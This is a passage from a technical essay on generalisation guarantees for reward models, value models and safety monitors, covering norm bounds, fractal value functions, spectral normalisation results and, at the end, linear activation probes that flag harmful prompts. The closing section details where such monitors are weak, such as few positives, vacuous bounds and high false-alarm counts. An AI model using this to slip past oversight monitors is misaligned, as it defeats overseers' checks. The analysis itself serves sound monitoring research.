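| gemma-2b-it | Skywork | 77.46 | 80.71 | 78.63 | 80.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 67.05 | 74.60 | 80.31 | 81.48 |

The average gain on Reasoning is 5.3 points. In a further test with five random seeds and 40,000 comparisons, the gain was 5.2 points, with an uncertainty of 2.1. In most of the pairs that only NormBT ranked correctly, the two responses were close together, as expected from the explanation. Replacing the distance between final hidden states with one based on cosine similarity, or on hidden states averaged over tokens, made the model slightly worse than one trained the standard way.

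The gain on programs may not extend far beyond RewardBench. On RM-Bench, code accuracy was 50.2% with standard training and 50.1% with NormBT, both no better than guessing. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 29.5% to 32.5%, still well below chance. Some of RewardBench's Reasoning pairs also have the format clue that Wu and colleagues found, so accuracy there doesn't measure reasoning alone.

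NormBT gives close pairs more weight, whereas the paraphrase penalty teaches the model to score close paraphrases alike. Each is right for some pairs, since two hidden states may be close either because the texts mean the same thing or because the backbone has failed to represent an important error. Xie and colleagues trained on data without equally rated pairs, and warn that NormBT could amplify noise if a dataset contains many near-duplicates.

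### The norm that a close pair needs

Reweighting the loss can help training find a better head, but it can't change what a head of a given norm is able to represent. Suppose two answers have hidden states 0.01 apart and their rewards should differ by 2. Then

$$2 = w\cdot(h_c-h_r)\le\|w\|\,\|h_c-h_r\| = 0.01\,\|w\|,$$

so the head needs a norm of at least 200. This is the best case, in which the weights point exactly along the difference between the hidden states. If 100 such pairs differ in 100 perpendicular directions, the head needs 200 along each direction and a total norm of at least 2,000. If all the errors shift the hidden state in the same direction, 200 is enough for every pair.

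The number 200 depends on the scale of the hidden states. Making them all 100 times longer would reduce the necessary norm to 2 without making the problem easier. The problem is hard because other pairs are much farther apart on the same scale. Suppose hidden states have length 1 and a typical pair is 0.5 apart. A head of norm 200 could give that pair a reward difference of 100, where the Bradley–Terry loss has almost no curvature.

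A larger norm also weakens the guarantee. With 100,000 independent comparisons, a frozen backbone and the ramp loss with a margin of 2, the share of new pairs misordered by a head of norm 200 is guaranteed to be at most 32 percentage points above the share of training pairs that fall short of the margin. With a norm of 20, the figure is about 4 points, but the head can score the close pair at most 0.2 apart, so it predicts a preference of at most 55% when the true preference is 88%.

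Average held-out loss can hide this failure. Predicting 55% instead of 88% adds about 0.26 nats to the expected loss on a close pair, but if only 2% of pairs are this close, the average rises by about 0.005 nats. Developers who choose the norm budget by average loss could therefore pick one that is too small for these pairs. Reporting loss and accuracy separately for close pairs would reveal the problem.

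A model with a small norm can still rank close pairs correctly, because a reward difference of 0.2 can have the right sign. But a small norm favors shortcuts. Suppose that right and wrong answers in the training data also differ in format. Format moves the hidden state by 0.5, and correctness moves it by 0.01 in a perpendicular direction. Producing a reward difference of 2 requires a norm of 4 using format alone and 200 using correctness alone. The lowest-norm head that uses both gets 99.96% of the difference from format. It ranks every such pair correctly, but swapping the formats makes it rank every pair wrongly.

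### Preferences that no reward can represent

A larger budget can help with a steep reward. It can't help when no single reward describes the preferences at all.

Cycles can arise even if every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. As with the earlier cycle, the best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same score.

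Developers can test for cycles without training a network. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a preference equal the reward difference, and reward differences around a loop must add to zero:

$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0.$$

With these three groups of raters, each preference has log-odds of $\ln2\approx0.69$, so the sum is 2.08. With 100 independent comparisons of each pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.37, and the cycle would be easy to detect. But preference datasets often contain only one comparison per pair, which is far too few for this test.

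Disagreement among raters causes trouble even when their preferences contain no cycles. Suppose 60% of raters value a short answer 2 units above a long one and 40% value it 2 units below. A randomly chosen rater picks the short answer 57.6% of the time, so the reward model learns a difference of only 0.31 units, as if raters were nearly indifferent, although they all have a clear preference. If the model were given each rater's group, its loss could fall from 0.68 to 0.37 nats. Increasing the norm budget cannot achieve this because it adds no information about the rater.

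Mixing the groups can also violate the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose there is also an answer of medium length, halfway between the other two, and the short and long answers now differ by 4 units for every rater. The learned difference between each neighbouring pair is 0.31, so the model predicts that 64.9% of choices will favour the short answer over the long one, but the actual figure is 59.6%. The model ranks the answers correctly, but no set of three scores gives all the right probabilities.

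Averaging can make a target seem easier to learn than it is. If the short and long answers are 0.1 apart, a head needs a norm of 20 to represent either group's difference of 2, but only 3.1 to represent the averaged difference of 0.31. A low-norm reward model may therefore fit the data well even when individual raters have strong preferences, because their disagreements cancel out in the average.

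### When the representation makes the target smooth

Texts that look alike can have very different hidden states. A language model that has learned to detect a wrong step could map a correct proof and its flawed copy to distant hidden states, which a small head could tell apart. The steepness would then be in the backbone, whose output would change greatly when one character changed. If pretraining fixed the backbone before anyone collected the comparisons, only the head's weights enter the linear bound, so the backbone's steepness doesn't weaken the guarantee.

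The evidence for this is mixed so far. Xie and colleagues found that pairs requiring careful reasoning had the closest hidden states, and Yang and colleagues found that a head on frozen features did worst. Both groups ran these tests on models with at most 3 billion parameters, and stronger models may separate errors better.

Fine-tuning can also create the separation. The growing distances that Hong and colleagues observed might mean that the network was learning to recognise good answers or that it was memorising its training pairs. To help tell which, they computed the effective rank of the hidden states, which measures how many directions the states use substantially. For the standard model, it was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench. With the sum-to-zero penalty, it was 33.5 and 33.6. The standard model thus appears to have compressed its training data into fewer directions,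 and this compression did not carry over to RM-Bench. But the two datasets differ in content, so the gap is not conclusive.

Developers could test a frozen representation by taking a set of correct solutions and making two copies of each, one paraphrased and one with a single wrong step. Suppose the wrong step moves the hidden state by 0.3 and the paraphrase moves it by 0.05. A head of norm 6.7 could then score the correct solution 2 higher than the wrong one, and paraphrasing could change a reward by at most 0.33. If the distances were swapped, the head would need a norm of 40 to produce the same difference, and a paraphrase could change a reward by up to 12.

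The direction each error moves the hidden state matters, as well as the distance. To check whether errors share a direction, developers could find the lowest-norm head that separates $m$ correct solutions from their flawed copies by at least 2, for increasing values of $m$. The problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the exact minimum whenever such a head exists. If the errors share a direction, the necessary norm levels off and the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$. If every error has its own perpendicular direction, the norm grows as $\sqrt m$, so collecting more pairs doesn't shrink the bound.

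## Fitting a value model: measured effects and irregular value functions

A value model has to learn every jump in the reward. It may also have to learn other jumps, because it predicts what happens over many future steps, and two almost identical states can lead to very different futures. Whether a value function is smooth therefore depends on the environment and the policy as well as the reward.

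### When a value function is smooth

Suppose that taking action $a$ in state $s$ gives a reward $r(s,a)$ and leads to the state $p(s,a)$. For any fixed action, the reward has Lipschitz constant $L_r$ in the state and the next state has Lipschitz constant $L_p$. The optimal value function, which gives the total discounted reward under the best possible policy, satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\big[r(s,a)+\gamma V^*(p(s,a))\big].$$

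We can compute it by starting with $V_0=0$ and applying the right side again and again. If $V_k$ has Lipschitz constant $L_k$, the bracket has a constant of at most $L_r+\gamma L_pL_k$ for every action, and taking the maximum over actions does not increase it. Adding up the steps gives

$$L_{V^*}\le L_r\big(1+\gamma L_p+(\gamma L_p)^2+\cdots\big)=\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma L_p},\qquad\text{if }\gamma L_p<1.$$

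At each step, $L_p$ multiplies the distance between the two futures and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of the next reward. The bound is finite only if the weight shrinks faster than the distance grows.

| $\gamma$ | $L_p$ | Bound on the Lipschitz constant of $V^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | $10\,L_r$ |
| 0.9 | 1.02 | $12\,L_r$ |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | $17\,L_r$ |
| 0.99 | 1 | $100\,L_r$ |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | $10{,}000\,L_r$ |
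| 0.99 | 1.02 | none |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, values can be as large as 100. A value function with a constant of $100\,L_r$ is therefore no steeper than the reward after dividing by 100. With $L_p=1.01$, however, the bound on the rescaled function is 100 times the reward's constant.

If episodes end after a fixed number of steps, the sum stops there and is always finite. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $L_p=1.02$, it is about 169 times $L_r$ for 100-step episodes and 1.75 million times $L_r$ for 1,000-step episodes.

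The derivation needs every action to be available in every state. If transitions are random, $L_p$ has to bound the distance between the distributions of next states, for example the average distance that remains after matching their outcomes as closely as possible. The result also concerns the value of the best policy, whereas a value model in training usually predicts the value of the current policy, which may choose different actions in neighbouring states. For example, if the reward equals the position and the policy moves left from any negative position and right from any other, the value function jumps at zero, although rewards and transitions are smooth for each fixed action. For the current policy, $L_r$ and $L_p$ must therefore include the effect of the policy choosing different actions in different states.

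When $\gamma L_p>1$, some regularity can survive. If rewards are also bounded, two futures that start a small distance apart take many steps to become completely different, and discounting has by then reduced the weight of what remains. Working this out gives a Hölder smoothness of at least

$$\alpha=\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{\ln L_p}.$$

For $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha$ is 0.51 when $L_p=1.02$ and 0.0145 when $L_p=2$. Halving the squared error at the classical minimax rate for a function of one input takes about 4 times as much data when $L_p=1.02$ and about 48 billion times as much when $L_p=2$.

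### A fractal value function from simple dynamics

*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2020) constructs an environment in which the distance between nearby states doubles at every step. The state is a number between 0 and 1. Action 0 doubles it and drops the whole-number part. Action 1 does the same but also adds $2^{-H}$, where $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the number of steps over which rewards matter. The reward is 1 if the state is at least one half and 0 otherwise, and taking action 1 reduces it by a small amount, $2(\gamma^{H-1}-\gamma^H)$.

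In binary, doubling shifts the digits one place to the left, and the reward is the first digit. To earn future rewards, an agent should put 1s further along, where later shifts will bring them to the front. If $\gamma=0.75$, then $H=4$, and action 1 adds $1/16$ and lowers the reward by 0.21. Starting from 0.375, the best policy proceeds as follows.

| Step | State | In binary | Best action | Reward |
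|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | .01100 | 1 | −0.21 |
| 1 | 0.8125 | .11010 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.6875 | .10110 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.4375 | .01110 | 1 | −0.21 |
| 4 onwards | 0.9375 | .11110 | 1 | 0.79 |

The total discounted reward is 1.73. An agent that only took action 0 would pass through 0.75 and 0.5 to 0 and stay there, for a total of 1.31.

The best action depends only on the fifth digit. In all these states that digit is 0, so the best action is 1. In state 0.40625, which is .01101 in binary, the fifth digit is 1, so the best action is 0, and it leads to the same next state, 0.8125. The optimal policy therefore switches every $1/32$ and has 32 pieces. In general it has $2^{H+1}$ pieces, or about $2.5\times10^{30}$ when $\gamma=0.99$.

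The value function is just as irregular. Immediately below one half, the digits are .01111…, and the agent collects a reward of 1 at every step after the first, for a value of 3. At one half, it collects 1 at the first step, but the remaining digits are all 0 and the value is 1.42. Dong and colleagues show that the optimal value function is a fractal that is not differentiable anywhere.

A norm budget cannot accommodate a value function this irregular. When $\gamma=0.99$, the advantage of one action over the other changes from about 0.36 to $-0.36$ or less between many neighbouring pieces, whose centres are $2^{-101}$ apart. A network that reproduced those values would need a Lipschitz constant above $10^{30}$ and a product norm at least as large. Approximation does not help much either, since Dong and colleagues prove that any piecewise linear policy that earns 92% of the optimal reward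 needs exponentially many pieces in $H$.

They also study training that receives the exact optimal values at $n$ states and picks the smallest-norm two-layer network among those that fit best. They prove that this network has at most $32n+1$ active units, because extra kinks between data points would increase the norm. It therefore has too few pieces unless $n$ is exponential in $H$. For smooth targets, this preference for simple functions is the reason to limit the norm, but here it guarantees failure at any realistic sample size.

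The example breaks the smoothness conditions in three ways: the reward jumps at one half, the state wraps around from 1 to 0, and states separate too fast. A version with five actions and Lipschitz transitions has the same value function, so the wrap-around is not essential. The jump in the reward is not essential either. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with continuous piecewise linear transitions, a reward equal to the state, and episodes of 10 steps. In 8.6% of them, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. With a generator designed to make the transitions fluctuate more, 68.7% had more than 1,000 pieces.

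In one such environment, the optimal policy had 765 pieces and the Q-function, which gives the value of each action, had about 40,000. DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm, failed to find a near-optimal policy there even with 16,384 hidden units and a million episodes. Adding a planner solved the problem. The planner looked three steps ahead using a learned model of the transitions, and used the value network only to estimate the value beyond those steps. In the original construction, looking $k$ steps ahead divides the number of pieces the value network needs by $2^k$. Search can therefore make up for some of the complexity that a small-norm value model cannot represent.

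It is unclear how common such value functions are in practice. Dong and colleagues tried several simulated robotics tasks, and in each one a large enough value network could reach the best known performance. They suggest that the norm of the weights might be a more informative measure of difficulty than the network's width.

### The gambler's problem

*The Gambler's Problem and Beyond* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows that the optimal value function in a textbook exercise is a fractal. A gambler has a fraction $s$ of a target sum and bets any part of it in each round, either doubling the bet or losing it. The game ends with a reward of 1 if the gambler reaches the target, or 0 if the gambler goes broke. The value of a state is the probability of reaching the target under the best strategy.

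When each bet loses with probability 0.6, betting as much as possible is optimal. From one half, a single bet decides the game, so the value is 0.4. From one quarter, the gambler needs to win twice, so the value is $0.4\times0.4=0.16$. From three quarters, it is $0.4+0.6\times0.4=0.64$. The value at each further midpoint is 0.6 times the value at its left neighbour plus 0.4 times the value at its right neighbour.

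At one half, the value function's slope is infinite on the left and zero on the right. On the left, the average slope is 0.96 between one quarter and one half and 1.15 between three eighths and one half, and it grows by 20% each time the distance to one half is halved. On the right, the average slope is 0.96 between one half and three quarters and 0.77 between one half and five eighths, and it shrinks by 20% with each halving. The same happens at every fraction whose denominator is a power of 2.

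The value function is irregular because the reward jumps from 0 to 1 at the target and the set of possible bets depends on the state. The transitions are not the cause, since two gamblers who stake the same amount stay exactly as far apart as before, so $L_p=1$. Many language-model tasks also give a reward only for a correct final answer.

A ReLU network can easily approximate the value function of the gambler's problem but cannot equal it exactly, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion that a neural network cannot obtain this function holds only in the strict sense. Without discounting, the function has a Hölder smoothness of about 0.74 when the losing probability is 0.6. At the minimax rate, halving the squared error takes 3.2 times as much data, compared with 2.8 times for a Lipschitz function. With discounting, the function has infinitely many jumps, and Wang and colleagues prove that any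 approximation with Lipschitz constant $L$ has an average error of at least $c/L$ for some constant $c$. For $\gamma=0.99$, $c$ is about 0.00001. A function with a fractal graph is therefore not necessarily hard to learn. The gambler's problem and Dong and colleagues' construction both have fractal graphs, but their smoothness exponents are very different, and so are the amounts of data needed to learn them.

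### Simple rules and complex values

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count logic gates to compare how hard an environment's rules and its values are to compute. In their first example, the state is a string of $n$ bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent earns a reward while all the bits are 0. A shallow circuit of moderate size can compute the next state and the reward. But flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is even or odd, so the agent can reach the rewarded state only if that number is even. The value function therefore has to compute whether it is even, a problem known as parity. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that no family of circuits with a fixed depth and a size polynomial in $n$ can do this. Zhu, Huang and Russell prove the same separation for a broader family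 of environments, in which part of the state determines which bit the agent can flip next.

The result does not transfer directly to neural networks, because the circuits consist of AND, OR and NOT gates, while a ReLU unit can also add up its inputs. Parity is a zigzag function of the number of 1s, so a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units can compute it. For 100 bits, the sum over hidden units that Yang and Zhou use as a norm is about 10,000, and the inputs have Euclidean length 10. Ignoring constants, a bound based on that norm needs about $10^{12}$ examples to bring the Rademacher complexity down to 0.1. The bound is therefore useless at realistic sample sizes for such a value function, even though a network can represent it.

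They also measured approximation error on five simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmark. After training an agent with soft actor–critic, a standard algorithm, they fitted small networks (two hidden layers of 32 units) to the next state, the reward and the optimal values along the agent's path. For all five robots, the relative error was largest for the values.

Two features of the test make the comparison less clear. The "optimal values" were the output of a trained network, so their irregularities may include that network's mistakes. The error for the next state was also measured relative to the average squared size of the state. A robot moves only slightly in one time step, so a network that just copied the current state could score well.

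### Values of unfinished text

For a language model, each action adds a token to the text so far. If two texts differ by one character, appending the same token to both leaves them one character apart, so $L_p=1$ in this distance. The smoothness condition still fails, because a single wrong digit may change the final reward from 1 to 0 and the policy may continue the two texts differently.

Such tasks often have no discounting and a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end. The value of an unfinished answer is then the probability that the current policy will complete it correctly. This probability may stay around 0.8 for many tokens, then fall to 0.2 when the policy writes a wrong sign. It might not fall at all if the policy usually corrects such mistakes, so the value function can be smoother than the reward.

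Developers can measure how much a wrong step changes the chance of a correct answer, because they can sample the policy as often as they like. Suppose they take an unfinished answer and a copy with one wrong step, generate 400 continuations of each, and count how many end correctly. The difference between the two success rates then has a standard error of at most about 0.035. If the success rates differ by 0.6 and the hidden states are 0.05 apart, a linear value head on a frozen backbone needs a norm of at least 12 to reproduce the difference.

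For a value head of norm at most 12, hidden states of length 1, and 100,000 independent answers that each contribute one state, the linear bound gives a Rademacher complexity of about 0.038. Predictions are clipped to between 0 and 1, where squared error has a slope of at most 2. If a head of norm 12 can represent the true values, the root-mean-square error of the learned values is then at most about 0.4. This is only slightly better than always predicting 0.5, which guarantees an error of at most 0.5 without any data.

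### Training on the model's own predictions

Apart from the irregularity of the target function, fitting a value model is often difficult because the targets change during training and the examples are not independent. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues, 2021) lists shifting data, highly correlated samples and updates that may not follow the gradient of any single loss as typical of reinforcement learning. DQN draws its training batches at random from the last million transitions and computes its targets with an older copy of the network, which reduces both problems but does not remove them.

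Each time training refreshes the older copy, it starts a new regression problem whose targets contain the errors from the previous round. If each round adds an error of at most $e$ in any state, the total error $E_k$ after $k$ rounds satisfies $E_{k+1}\le e+\gamma E_k$ and can accumulate to $e/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.1 per round can grow to 10. This argument requires a bound on the largest error in any state, but a norm bound controls only the average error over the training distribution.

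A uniform bound can account for the moving target, though the bound is looser. The prediction error on a transition is $r+\gamma V'(s')-V(s)$, where $V'$ is the older copy. If both networks stay within the same norm limit, the complexity of these errors is at most $1+\gamma$ times that of one network, by the argument used for reward differences. The bound holds for every pair of networks in the class, so it applies even though $V'$ learned from the same data. The transitions still have to be independent.

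But a small prediction error does not imply accurate values. For example, if answers are 100 tokens long, with a reward of 0 or 1 at the end and no discounting, a value model that always outputs 0.5 matches its own next prediction at every token except the last, where its squared error is 0.25. Its average loss is only 0.0025, although its output does not distinguish answers that will succeed from those that will fail. Similarly, Wang and colleagues prove that, without discounting, the Bellman equation for the gambler's problem has solutions other than the true value function. Some of them equal a single constant, 1 or more, at every state between 0 and the target. A norm penalty would favour such a solution because a flat function needs only very small weights.

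Training on returns avoids this, since the target is the reward that actually followed. In the example, the constant model would have a loss of 0.25 at every token. However, all 100 states of an answer share a single outcome, so the effective $n$ for a thousand answers is 1,000, not 100,000.

Bootstrapping, which means training a model on its own predictions, can also diverge. For example, suppose a linear value model with a single weight $w$ is trained on a transition from a state whose feature is 1 to a state whose feature is 2. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero. The model predicts $w$ for the first state and $2w$ for the second, and with $\gamma=0.99$ the target for the first state is $1.98w$. If training repeats this transition without also correcting the second state, each step with a learning rate of 0.1 increases $w$ by 9.8%. After 100 steps, the weight is more than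 10,000 times its starting value. A cap of 2 on the weight would stop the growth and leave predictions of 2 and 4, which are still wrong but which later data could correct. This protection against divergence is separate from the statistical benefit that motivates norm bounds.

### Normalising one layer of an Atari agent

Gogianu and colleagues applied spectral normalisation to agents that learn to play Atari games. They normalised only the layer before the output, which has the most weights, dividing its weights by their estimated spectral norm whenever that norm exceeded 1. They left all other settings unchanged.

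The next table gives scores over 54 games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player. C51 is a variant of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of returns, and Rainbow adds five further improvements to C51.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with Adam | 358 | 119 |
| DQN with Adam, one layer normalised | 720 | 178 |
| C51 | 779 | 182 |
| C51, one layer normalised | 1,073 | 248 |
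| Rainbow (published scores) | 855 | 227 |

The median rose too, which matters because a few games with huge scores can dominate the mean. Normalisation lowered the score in 3 of the 54 games for DQN and in 11 for C51. The comparison with Rainbow is less reliable, because the C51 baseline in these experiments was well above the 523 and 633 that earlier papers reported.

Constraining every layer made the agents worse. In five-layer networks, performance fell once normalisation covered more than half of the layers. Gogianu and colleagues point out that good value functions for Atari games are not smooth. In Pong, the same move may be harmless in one frame but lose the point in the next, when the ball is close to the paddle. They also cite earlier findings by Huster et al. and Anil et al. that ReLU networks can express fewer functions when every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1.

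The experiment normalised only one layer, which does not limit the product norm because the other layers can grow freely. To find out whether the agents' values nevertheless became smoother, the researchers trained 2,400 agents on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They ran the best version of each agent for 100,000 steps and recorded the steepest slope of its values. Normalised networks were often steeper than ordinary ones and still scored higher. Smoothness and score were strongly related in Space Invaders but unrelated in Breakout. A gradient penalty, which discourages steep slopes directly, generally lowered the scores and at best made no difference.

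In their most informative test, Gogianu and colleagues left the network's function unconstrained and divided only the gradients by the spectral norms before passing them to Adam. This recovered the gain from normalisation on MinAtar. It helped even when they used the norms of all hidden layers, although networks failed to train when spectral normalisation was applied to all of those layers.

Their explanation is the small constant $\epsilon$ that Adam adds to the gradient's typical size before dividing by the sum. Dividing all gradients by $\rho$ has the same effect as multiplying $\epsilon$ by $\rho$. For example, if the typical gradient is 0.001 and $\epsilon=0.0001$, a consistent gradient moves a weight by 91% of the learning rate with $\rho=1$, 50% with $\rho=10$, and 9% with $\rho=100$. The spectral norms increase during training, so the steps become smaller, especially for weights with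 small gradients. Multiplying $\epsilon$ by the norms directly produced a similar improvement.

These tests show that a change in optimisation is enough to produce the gain on small games with DQN. The researchers did not repeat them on the full Atari games, so smoothness may also have an effect there. The tests still undermine the explanation that the Atari agents improved because a simpler class of functions generalises better. Developers who want only the higher score could adjust the optimiser and leave the weights unconstrained.

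### Deeper critics

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, studied agents with two networks, a critic that scores actions (the value model) and an actor that learns to choose actions the critic scores highly. These agents usually have small networks. They replaced the critic's two hidden layers with four larger transformer-style blocks with residual connections and layer normalisation, and enlarged the actor in the same way. They then compared training with and without spectral normalisation on every linear layer except the first and last.

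One set of experiments used DrQ-v2, an agent that learns to control simulated bodies from images. The scores are averages over ten random seeds.

| Task | Small network | Large network | Large network, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup catch | 967 | 107 | 975 |
| Walker walk | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Cartpole (sparse reward) | 1,000 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Hopper stand | 404 | 3 | 797 |
| Reacher easy | 756 | 77 | 802 |

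Normalisation took the larger network from almost useless to at least as good as the small one. In a second set of experiments, on 15 tasks with a different agent, the small network averaged 641 and the large normalised one averaged 782.

Bjorck and colleagues compared the losses of a large and a small network on stored training data, using one task where the large network failed. The large network's loss became much higher than the small one's, whereas overfitting should have made it lower. The actor and critic gradients also grew and spiked suddenly. This evidence points to unstable training rather than estimation error, although the losses are hard to compare because each network helps set its own targets.

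The researchers attribute the effect to the gradient the actor learns from. This gradient passes through every layer of the critic, and large spectral norms can amplify it at each one. Limiting the norms keeps the gradient at a reasonable size. On this account, a low Lipschitz constant is useful even if it doesn't improve generalisation.

The normalised critic still has no useful certified bound. Its four residual connections can multiply a difference between two inputs by 16 even if every block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, layer normalisation can increase it much further, and the first and last layers are unconstrained. This remaining freedom may partly explain why normalising nearly every layer worked here but failed for Atari agents with plain networks.

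### A Lipschitz limit in place of an ensemble

Smoothness has a more direct use when an agent learns from simulated experience. A model-based agent trains a dynamics model to predict the next state and trains its value model partly on those predictions. If a predicted state is 0.05 away from the true one, the predicted value can be off by up to 0.5 when the value model has a Lipschitz constant of 10, and by up to 5 when the constant is 100.

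Many such agents use an ensemble of dynamics models, and *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) proposes that the ensemble works by making the value model smoother. Its members' predictions differ and include random noise, so the value model is trained on several slightly different next states and learns to give them similar values. On a simulated humanoid, the paper compares a single deterministic model with an ensemble of seven probabilistic ones, over eight random seeds. The two had similar errors in predicting the next state, but the value model trained with the ensemble had a much smaller upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, and its values changed much less when the predicted state was wrong.

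The researchers then replaced the ensemble with one deterministic dynamics model and limited the value model's steepness directly. They did this either with spectral normalisation or by searching for the small changes to the state that altered the value most and penalising the resulting difference. They report that this gave better final performance than ensembles on five MuJoCo tasks and took less computation.

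The paper also proves an error bound, which shows why a tighter limit on the Lipschitz constant is not always better. A smaller constant reduces the harm from wrong predictions but increases the error in fitting values, since the true value function may be steep. The bound assumes deterministic transitions and independent samples from a fixed distribution, so it does not cover the shifting data of real training. It also contains a factor of $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 19,800 for $\gamma=0.99$.

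The Lipschitz constant in that bound is local. It covers only states within about the dynamics model's error of those in the training data. A value model can therefore satisfy the condition and still be steep elsewhere, for instance at the moment a robot falls, provided the dynamics model is accurate enough there to distinguish the states on either side of the change. A product norm limits the slope everywhere, including where the values need to change quickly.

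## Fitting a monitor: few examples and rare positives

A value model may need a large norm because its target is irregular. A monitor often has a simpler target, but the behaviour developers most want to catch is usually rare, so they have few examples of it.

### A linear probe

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It computes a score $w\cdot h+b$ from an activation vector $h$ of the monitored model and flags the input if the score is above a threshold, which we can set to zero by adjusting $b$. Developers usually fit the probe by logistic regression, minimising cross-entropy plus an $\ell_2$ penalty proportional to $\|w\|^2$.

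Suppose activations have length 1, the weights have norm at most 1, and there are 2,000 examples. Without the intercept $b$, the linear bound $MB/\sqrt n$ is 0.022. If the activations are all at right angles to each other, the probe can reach this value exactly by giving each example a score of size 0.022 whose sign matches its coin toss, so no smaller bound is possible for such data.

But a score of 0.022 is very close to the threshold. Suppose developers count a training example as correct only if its score is on the correct side of the threshold by at least 0.1. The ramp loss for this margin has a Lipschitz constant of 10, which raises the complexity to 0.22. The error rate on new data is then at most the share of training examples that fall short of the margin, plus 0.45 and a confidence term of 0.03.

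We can also ask how many examples the probe could memorise. If it can give $m$ activations every possible pattern of labels with a margin of 0.1, then for every choice of signs $\epsilon_i$ there is a $w$ with

$$0.1\,m\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^m\epsilon_i\,w\cdot h_i\;\le\;\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^m\epsilon_ih_i\Big\|.$$

The squared length on the right averages $m$ over all choices of signs, so $0.01\,m^2\le m$ and $m$ is at most 100. This limit doesn't depend on the number of entries in the activations. If no margin is required, a probe on 4,096 entries can typically fit any labelling of all 2,000 examples.

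Published probes are less constrained than this example. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts by minimising $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ plus $C$ times the summed loss over 3,200 prompts. They tried values of $C$ from 0.0001 to 1, and the best value on held-out data was always 0.001 or 0.003, which are strong penalties. As with a penalised reward model, the trained weights must score at least as well on this objective as zero weights, so $\tfrac12\|w\|^2\le Cn\ln2$. This caps the norm at 2.1 for $C=0.001$ and at 67 for $C=1$, the software's default.

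However, Shire and Kim also rescale every entry of the activations to have variance 1, so a vector with 4,096 entries has a typical length of 64. The linear bound for $C=0.001$ is then about 2.4, over a hundred times 0.022. A guarantee with a margin of 1 would be vacuous unless the actual norm is far below the cap. The probes still worked well on new prompts from the same datasets, with an AUROC (the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative) between 0.91 and 0.99.

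### Two guarantees instead of one

Suppose one input in 10,000 has the property. A monitor that never fires is wrong on 0.01% of inputs, and a bound that adds 45 percentage points cannot distinguish it from a good monitor. Reducing the 45 points to 0.01 would take 40 billion examples. A random sample of 2,000 inputs would also have an 82% chance of containing no positives.

Developers therefore need separate guarantees for the miss rate, which is the share of positives that the monitor fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of negatives that it flags. They can collect the two classes separately and apply the margin argument to each. With $n_+$ independent positives and a margin of $\theta$,

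$$\text{miss rate}\;\le\;\text{share of training positives below the margin}+\frac{2MB}{\theta\sqrt{n_+}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n_+}}.$$

The bound on false alarms has the same form, with the number of negatives $n_-$ in place of $n_+$. The two bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. Adding negatives does not tighten the bound on misses, because that bound uses $n_+$.

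For example, suppose there are 25 positives and 1,975 negatives, with activations all at right angles to each other. A probe with $w$ equal to 0.2 times the sum of the positive activations has norm 1. It gives each positive a score of 0.2 and each negative a score of 0, so with an intercept of $-0.1$ every training example has a margin of 0.1. The probe has memorised the positives, which need not have anything in common, and it would miss a new positive at right angles to all of them.

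The next table uses a norm of 1, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence. The last column gives the guarantee for a probe that developers fixed before testing and that makes no errors on the same number of fresh examples.

| Examples of the class | Points added by the norm bound | Limit on error rate after a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 214 (vacuous) | 3% |
| 2,000 | 48 | 0.15% |
| 40,000 | 11 | 0.0075% |
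| 4,000,000 | 1.1 | 0.000075% |

Testing on even 100 held-out positives gives a much better guarantee than the norm bound does. To limit false alarms, developers can set the threshold after training, just above the highest score among 299 fresh negatives. The false-alarm rate is then at most 1% with 95% confidence, whatever the norm of the weights, but a high threshold misses more positives.

A 1% false-alarm rate may still be too high when positives are rare. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), the best probe caught 43% of positives at that rate. The test sets contained equal numbers of positives and negatives, so 98% of its alarms would be correct. If only one input in 10,000 were positive, a million inputs would produce 43 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

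### Probes in deployed systems

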